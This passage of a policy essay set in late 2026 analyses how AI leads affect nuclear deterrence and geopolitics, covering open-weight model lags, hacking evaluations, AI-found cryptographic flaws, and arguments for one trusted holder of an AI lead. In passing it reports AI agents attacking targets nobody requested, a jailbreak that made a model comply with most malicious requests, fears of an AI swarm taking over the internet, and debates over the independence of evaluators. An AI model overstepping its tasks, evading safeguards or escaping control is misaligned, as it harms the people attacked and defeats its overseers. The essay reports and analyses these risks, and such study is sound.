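An attack on command systems would aim to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Fearon proposes isolating these systems much more strictly from outside networks and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. An attack on communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's officers, but doubts that nuclear command would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

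Fearon argues convincingly that a leader could not be confident of a disarming strike, but the argument is less reassuring about what happens while rivals adapt. Some of the countermeasures are alarming. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could lead to an accident or a panic, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch is safe from hackers but cannot be called back. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore the ability to retaliate would bring its own dangers, and that fear of a first strike could make a severe crisis worse.

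Countermeasures also take time, and how long depends on politics and organisation. The leader faces delays too. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that armed forces that can't absorb AI are like a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut, and that AI's effect depends mostly on whether they can absorb it.

### How far behind are the followers?

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models. This gap is a reasonable guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

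*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

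Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported a score of 55 for the model on a different index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. For hacking ability, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a lag of six to seven months in October, though some scores came from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

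*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train it on them by accident, so the private tests probably measure the lag better.

Estimates for China as a whole vary widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). A small percentage and a lag of several months can describe the same gap. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8 per cent below the leader, Claude Fable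 5.2, which corresponds to a lag of three months.

China's lag also depends on what the United States does. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If much of their progress comes from the United States, Chinese developers can stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake. In that case, they might also slow down if American companies did.

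A country whose AI models are only a few months behind a rival's may still be able to run far fewer copies of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If both countries had equally good and efficient models, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies as China. That could matter a great deal if the copies were doing military research.

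### Private models and faster research

All these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose the leader waits four months before releasing each model and the follower releases its models immediately. A measured lag of three months is then a real lag of seven. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct.

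Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that leading companies Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but much less is known about them.

The lead may also be growing faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

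The effect on a lead depends on whether followers also speed up. Suppose a follower is behind by three months of progress at the old pace, and the leader now moves twice as fast.

| After one year | Follower keeps the old pace | Follower also doubles its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old pace | 15 | 3 |
| Time since the leader was at the follower's level | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |

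In the right-hand column, the follower seems to be catching up if we measure its lag in months, but the gap in ability hasn't changed. A shrinking lag is therefore weaker evidence of a shrinking advantage when everyone is speeding up.

The lags between released models did not grow during 2026 in the way the left-hand column would suggest. That is some evidence that followers are keeping up. But METR's finding is about work inside one company, and its effects might appear first in models that outsiders can't test.

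### Claude Mythos and its followers

Anthropic announced a preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them that the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important systems first. The US government later issued changing orders about who could use it. At the time, others were forecast to match the model within 6 to 18 months.

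AISI tests hacking ability partly on simulated company networks. One test is a 32-step attack involving about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Both models date from April, and they scored 165 and 162 respectively on Epoch's hacking index, so OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic within weeks.

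Chinese developers needed longer. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at the time but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In July CAISI and AISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model must turn a known flaw into a complete attack. Kimi K3 did poorly overall, scoring 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

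Three months later, in October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index, only five points below Mythos Preview, although the best closed models had by then reached 171. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 studied repairs that had not yet reached users and used them to produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

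Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved so much that the company decided to make it worse at hacking before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Its score on one test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent (The Next Web, October 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent.

Even after these cuts, the model was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

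Moonshot published the weights about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and about five months after the release of Mythos 5. The forecast was therefore right, with the match coming near the early end of its range. The American lead in hydrogen weapons had lasted about as long. Simulated networks are easier targets than real ones with staff watching for intruders, so the results don't show that anyone with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended company.

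AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Defenders have used some of that time, but with difficulty. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws that strained the people who respond to such emergencies.

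A lead of this kind is also hard to keep as a weapon. If the holder helps companies repair the flaws its AI finds, it can no longer exploit them, but if it keeps the flaws secret, its own companies remain exposed to anyone else who discovers them.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. It hides secrets in problems that require finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that three of the papers support the security of some lattice methods and one describes a new attack.

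The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. As a rough illustration, for a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many to run in practice.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the American lattice-based encryption standards, though it expects the attack to improve. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) advised organisations to continue switching to the new standards.

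Other discoveries remain unpublished. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that they concern encryption now in use and led American officials to urge a faster switch, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, then reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026), which relays a New York Times story, the agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause. They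 said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) is a reply to the idea of slowing research down. Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but thinks the research should continue at full speed, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

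Public-key cryptography is a good precedent for this view, though it also shows that secrets can last for years. British intelligence discovered the method, which now protects much of the internet, and kept it secret until academics found it independently. Pruet and colleagues use this example to argue that a sufficiently good AI could rediscover technical secrets without any spying, and could do so in a small data centre, unseen by outsiders. Learning that a weakness exists also helps rivals, because they then know the search is worthwhile.

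A pause by two American companies would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. It might still gain some months, which organisations could use because switching to new encryption is slow. But a pause would also delay research into better defences, and Goldwasser is right that a government shouldn't plan on keeping such a discovery to itself.

Even a short lead in codebreaking can have lasting effects. Intelligence agencies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. Switching to stronger encryption later won't protect messages they have already copied.

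The findings are a reason for nuclear command systems to rely less on encryption that depends on hard mathematical problems. The printed random codes that Fearon suggests can avoid this weakness. If a code is truly random, at least as long as the message, and never reused, no amount of computing power can break the encryption.

### When would a lead become a monopoly?

A lead of a few months matters little if AI improves smoothly, but much more if its abilities arrive in jumps. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military move that looks attractive but turns out to be a trap ten decisions later. A side whose AI can plan only nine decisions ahead falls into the trap, while a side whose AI can plan ten ahead avoids it and can set such traps for others. A small difference in computing power could therefore have a large effect. They also describe an intermediate case, in which AI becomes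 extraordinary in a narrow area such as hacking while improving more steadily elsewhere.

The leader also has to turn its new ability into something usable before rivals respond. Suppose AI discovers a way to detect submarines, but the sensor network takes five years to build. If a rival notices after one year and needs three more to put missiles on trucks or in lakes, it will be ready a year before the network is. A cyberweapon needs almost no construction, so the leader could use it on the first day and would have the advantage until rivals repaired their systems or built a similar weapon.

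A strategic monopoly is therefore harder to achieve than the short lags might suggest. Software advantages are quick to use, but they spread quickly too, and software alone probably can't neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons for long. The advantages that might do so mostly require large amounts of hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide.

A lead could still become a monopoly under some conditions. AI would have to speed up AI research so much that the leader kept pulling away, and followers would have to lose access to the chips, model outputs and ideas that now help them keep up. The leader would also need to shorten the construction phase, perhaps with automated factories, or hide it until it was too late for rivals to respond. It would also need enough confidence in untested weapons to threaten a nuclear-armed rival with them. A leader might try to gain a monopoly sooner by using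 a temporary advantage to sabotage its rivals' AI projects.

METR's finding suggests that the research speed-up has begun at one company. The other conditions do not appear to hold at the end of 2026. Chinese developers released a model comparable to Mythos 5 within about five months, and there is no public evidence that anyone can reliably find missile submarines. These conclusions call for caution mainly because the most capable models are private.

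## What is the case for letting one trusted side keep the lead?

Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and some writers think the United States should widen that gap to years. They expect someone to take the lead regardless, and they would prefer a democracy with enough time to be careful.

### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and uncompromising version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to complete decades of military research in a few years. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The armies were about the same size, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than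 3,000.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can't support his claim about nuclear powers.

The lead is also meant to give developers time to make their systems safe. Suppose they discover, during very rapid progress, that they need six months to make sure they can control their systems. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. A country that is two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop.

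Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide that time. In the 1980s each superpower had thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win everything with a secret crash programme. He would therefore have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

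The argument needs all of these premises:

1. A lead of a few years in superintelligence is decisive, even against nuclear weapons.
2. China will compete seriously, and a victorious dictatorship could make its rule permanent.
3. The United States can build a long lead and stop spies from stealing it.
4. It will spend part of the lead on safety.
5. A losing China will take the deal instead of attacking.
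6. The United States will keep its side of the deal.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges some of the dangers, writing that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous" and that whoever holds superintelligence will feel a terrible temptation to crush dissent. The fifth premise faces the commitment problem. The third has not held so far, since the gap at the end of 2026 is much closer to two months than to two years.

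### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes a related case. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the Chinese companies whose chip supply it wants to cut. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

American technology companies have invoked Chinese competition before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would make the country fall behind. Anthropic differs because it also asks for binding rules on AI companies, including itself. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company had also turned away customers by barring firms majority-owned from China and other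 restricted regions, wherever those firms are based. But the ban also benefits Anthropic, because it makes the company's models harder for Chinese rivals to copy.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and when an American company makes an advance like Claude Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, China is a few months behind, adopts AI faster and sells cheap, adequate systems around the world.

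Anthropic first argues that computing power largely decides who leads, and that the United States can deny it to China. The paper cites an analysis which expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and training their models on the answers of American models. It argues that they would fall behind if governments closed these routes.

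Chinese executives agree that chips matter. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying that his company's problem was the bans on chips and had never been money. The claim that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of one or two years is a guess, because nobody has managed to close them.

The second premise is that a large lead makes developers more careful. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that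 Chinese safeguards were weaker, but they don't show that a close race weakens American ones.

Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. Nuclear history gives this premise little support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and agreed to limit strategic weapons only after reaching rough parity.

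The paper is more persuasive on what would have happened if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first. The Chinese government, which already hacks foreign companies and agencies, would have had first use of it. This is a good reason to want the first such model to be held by someone who will help defenders. It supports a lead long enough to repair important systems, and that might take much less than two years.

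### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that democracies share the lead through a coalition that grows by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

| | How the coalition would work |
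|---|---|
| **Who joins** | Like-minded democracies first, then other countries willing to meet its standards, and ideally the whole world |
| **What members share** | Chips and the machines that make them, safety standards, economic benefits, intelligence, and defence against AI attacks |
| **What members must do** | Reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties |
| **What outsiders lose** | Access to the chip supply chain for adversaries, and the benefits of membership for everyone else outside |

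This plan combines the two responses to a capability shift by spreading power among the members and relying on them, as a group, to dominate everyone else. Amodei's list of what to share includes chips but not the trained parameters of the best models, so most members would probably still depend on American companies for those.

The allies would have some influence over the United States in return. Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies supply essential parts of the chip industry, and their governments could refuse to cooperate if the United States abused its position. They would have less influence over how it used chips it already owned.

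The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that democracies weaken their claim to make the rules if they build a system to keep others out. It proposes a United Nations process on verification instead. Amodei can reply that any country that meets the standards can join. That answer works for a country that could easily change its surveillance and policing policies, but the Chinese Communist Party would probably read the same standards as a demand to give up some of its means of staying in power.

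Amodei doesn't assume that democratic governments can safely hold the lead. He warns of a surprise seizure of power, perhaps with an army of drones that obeys unlawful orders, and notes that companies have captured the state in the past. He writes that AI may soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, put them under the oversight of courts and legislatures, and give people facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. For companies, he points to structures like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

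Most of these checks protect people inside the coalition. A country outside it would have no court to appeal to and no vote.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

By September, Amodei wanted to use some of the lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

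Other insiders had asked for a slower pace before he did. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to prepare for one through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where current law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

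Amodei would let democracies slow down on their own only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*. But Amodei also says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With China a few months behind, most of that time would have to come from tighter chip controls, which would lengthen the lead, or from an agreement under which China slowed down too.

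Amodei wants both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, supports talks with China while keeping the export controls. It calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. It also proposes a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside companies
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
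- a slower pace at the frontier

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself, because Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares, and that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares the evaluators, can rely on serious government penalties. The November essay partly answers this by calling for legislation.

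In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's strategy of trying to stay ahead so that its safety practices will spread to other companies, because this encourages them to race as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though he thinks this works less well. That concession weakens the safety argument for Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, but not the argument about China.

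### Could absolute power improve its holder?

Seth Herd, who writes about making AI do what people intend, went much further in August 2026. Herd argued that one person with secure control of an obedient superintelligence would probably rule well, and that several rivals who each controlled one would be more dangerous.

The argument starts from the claim that most people wish others more good than harm. Rulers have caused suffering mainly because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or believed bad information. A Soviet official once promised to triple his region's meat production and ruined its herds in the attempt. A ruler with a superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and could get the truth by asking it. Herd expects such a person to become better over decades or centuries.

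Rivals would lack this security because each could use AI to invent new weapons or build stronger AI, so any balance between them might collapse with the next invention. The most ruthless of them would have an advantage, and protecting everyone might require surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power anyway. Herd makes this argument only about future AI that could threaten humanity, and would prefer that nobody build it until people understand it better.

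Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that the people most likely to gain control would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. Herd stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. If they were right, the argument for one ruler would be stronger than it sounds, because a balance with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year would pass a total risk of 10 per cent in eleven years. But survivors might recover from the collapse of a balance, which they could not do under a bad ruler with permanent control.

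No ruler has ever had the kind of security Herd describes, so history can't show whether the psychological premise is true. King Leopold II of Belgium still poses a problem for it. He treated Belgians tolerably while his agents brutalised the people of the Congo, over whom he had far more power. Herd attributes the brutality to Leopold's desire for rubber, which an AI-assisted ruler would not need to extract by force. However, a ruler who doesn't need people's labour also has one less reason to keep them alive and content.

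Safety and wealth don't reliably make people kind, either. Many very rich people still compete for status and admiration, even though they are about as secure as anyone has ever been. Herd accepts that this motive would remain. A ruler could also order the AI to flatter them. Herd replies that the ruler would remember giving the order, but this assumes a ruler already inclined to face criticism. By "purify" Herd means that a person's values would become more consistent with one another, which is good only if those values were decent to begin with.

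The biggest problem is timing. Herd thinks that competing for power makes people worse, and anyone seeking absolute security would first have to win such a competition, possibly against nuclear-armed states. The winner would begin to improve only after the most dangerous period, which would already have shaped them.

### Do the reasons for racing also argue against it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argues that they make racing self-defeating. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes building it.

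The leader could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then the leader wouldn't need to race them. The leader might hide its project, though huge data centres are hard to hide and spies are hard to keep out. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety.

Even if the leader avoided war, its developers might lose control of their AI. That risk is highest when AI improves extremely fast, which a decisive advantage probably requires. If they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one.

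Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for one side are:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

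The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone and winning. If that value were 9, *p* would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were more than 10, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would clearly choose a high number, because he expects an American victory to bring safety and a stable settlement. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because of the dangers on the way to victory.

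In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

Aschenbrenner replies that a secret programme could break any agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. They concede that verification would get harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Their claim that the project would look different already seems doubtful. Companies now also use the general models they sell to help build the next generation, so inspectors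 looking for a separate superintelligence project might not find one.

Their argument also weakens Anthropic's case less than Aschenbrenner's. Anthropic describes a contest with no end point, and a lead that is useful but not decisive gives China less reason to attack. But such a lead would also protect democracies less, and Anthropic's favourable scenario does include an "overwhelming AI advantage".

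### How the lead looks from behind

Several critics say that Amodei ignores the security dilemma. Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could prompt China's leaders to move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in Singapore's The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

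*Please don't win the AI race* reverses the roles in a hypothetical where China's public models are about six months ahead, informants report rumours of much better secret ones, and Beijing refuses to discuss how to govern them. Few American officials would take comfort from a Chinese promise to use the lead responsibly. Anthropic's own example about Mythos Preview raises the same concern from China's side, since China really did face a rival with first access to that model. The paper quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

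Amodei and Anthropic have some answers. They support safety talks with Chinese experts, and the coalition could eventually admit anyone. Amodei's November essay also welcomes White House steps toward an incident hotline with China, so some cooperation is still possible despite the rivalry. If the United States held back and China took the lead, the dilemma would remain, because the United States would then have the same fears.

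These answers show that the critics overstate the charge, but they wouldn't reassure the Chinese government. Safety talks and a hotline reduce the risk of an accident, but they don't limit what the United States could do with a two-year lead, and neither Anthropic nor Amodei proposes a limit that China could check.

### What is the lead for, and how long must it last?

Bauschard asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots in its factories, and neither advantage matters militarily unless it changes what one side can do to the other. Anthropic partly anticipates this objection. It treats model quality as the most important front, but it also counts how widely a country uses AI, how much of the world runs on its systems and how well its political system withstands the economic disruption. Anthropic doesn't explain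 why 12 to 24 months is the right lead, or which Chinese abilities such a lead would hold back.

Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet treats it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China. Amodei could answer that both dangers are real and that the lead gives developers time to work on control. If so, the lead should end when they have solved that problem, or when some agreement makes the lead unnecessary. Aschenbrenner at least names such a point, the deal with a defeated rival. The contest Anthropic describes has no end point, so it isn't clear when the lead should end.

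All these arguments assume that whoever holds the lead will keep behaving well, and the longer the lead has to last, the more they depend on that assumption. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on future American leaders keeping a promise that nobody can enforce. Amodei's depends on the strongest members of his coalition remaining democracies, and on companies using the extra time from a slower pace for safety. Only Herd tries to explain why good behavior would last, and that explanation relies on untested psychology.

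Anthropic's favourable scenario would almost immediately test the premise that one side can be trusted with the lead. In it, an American company makes its great advance in 2028, and China catches up in 2029 or 2030. The United States will inaugurate its next president in January 2029, so the president in office when the lead begins will not be in office a year or two later.

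## Can a trustworthy holder be identified, and will it stay trustworthy?

Relying on one holder requires choosing a trustworthy one, and it must stay trustworthy for as long as its lead lasts. History offers far more evidence about whether holders stay trustworthy than about how to choose them well.

### Candidates who judge themselves fit

Distrust of whoever was ahead helped to create two of today's leading AI companies. Sebastian Mallaby recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations conversation that one idea in the field's early days was for a single laboratory to develop advanced AI on behalf of all humanity. Without competitors, it could have tested every model several times before releasing it. But in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, and a year later a group that didn't want Google to control such a technology founded OpenAI. Several people then left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements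 over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Both groups may have been right to worry, and each decided to build the technology itself.

Most of those competing for great power sincerely think they should hold it, because people who doubt that they should rarely compete for it. They also know their own intentions but have to guess a rival's from its behaviour.

Outsiders aren't neutral judges either. Karpf says people read Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier as either responsible leadership or a sales pitch, depending on what they already thought of him. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still doesn't want to leave the decision to him. All of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and Karpf expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. On this view, a holder's good character isn't enough to make it fit to hold power.

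### What counts as evidence?

Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's own funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on those funders. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gives METR.

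The evaluators have done somewhat better than this so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, METR said publicly that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. METR can publish its findings, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them.

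Mallaby would prefer a compulsory federal authority that tests frontier models before release, as American regulators already do with aircraft and medicines. That would take the judgement away from the companies. But while tests can show whether a model helps a stranger build a biological weapon, they provide little evidence about what the model's owner will do with it.

Past good behaviour is weak evidence too. Suppose half of all candidates are trustworthy and always behave well, while the other half behave well 90 per cent of the time as long as rivals and courts can punish them. After seeing a candidate behave well once, an observer should raise the probability that it is trustworthy from 50 per cent to only 53. Patell and Guest describe this difficulty with promises of American restraint. Better evidence would have to come from occasions when a candidate could have gained by misbehaving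 without risk of punishment, and outsiders see few of those.

They see even fewer as control becomes more concentrated. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies and make it less transparent. An episode from June 2026 shows why transparency matters. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos whose safeguards passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Users were told about these switches, except when the safeguards suspected distillation. AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible as well. It did so only because outsiders were using the model and could complain, which they cannot do when a model stays inside the company.

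### The arithmetic of lasting trust

Suppose a trustworthy holder is found, but each year it has a probability *h* of turning untrustworthy. The probability that it is still trustworthy after *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. If *h* is 3 per cent, that probability is 74 per cent after 10 years and 40 per cent after 30. If *h* is 5 per cent, it is 60 per cent after 10 years and 21 per cent after 30.

These figures are lower if the original choice is in doubt. If the judges had only an 80 per cent chance of choosing well and the yearly risk is 3 per cent, the chance that the holder is trustworthy after ten years is 59 per cent. When a company holds the capability and a government can give it orders, both have to stay trustworthy. If both start out trustworthy and each has an independent yearly risk of 3 per cent, the chance that both still are after ten years is 54 per cent.

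The formula assumes that a holder never recovers, which is too pessimistic for most purposes. If bad spells last eight years on average, a holder with a yearly risk of 3 per cent is trustworthy about 81 per cent of the time in the long run, but it has a 60 per cent chance of at least one bad spell in 30 years. The 81 per cent figure matters more if other countries could survive the bad spells and repair the damage. If the holder has a decisive advantage, its first bad government might never have to leave, so the 60 per cent figure matters more.

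### How often do democracies break down?

The right value of *h* depends on what counts as becoming untrustworthy. For a democratic holder, the easiest failure to measure is the breakdown of democracy.

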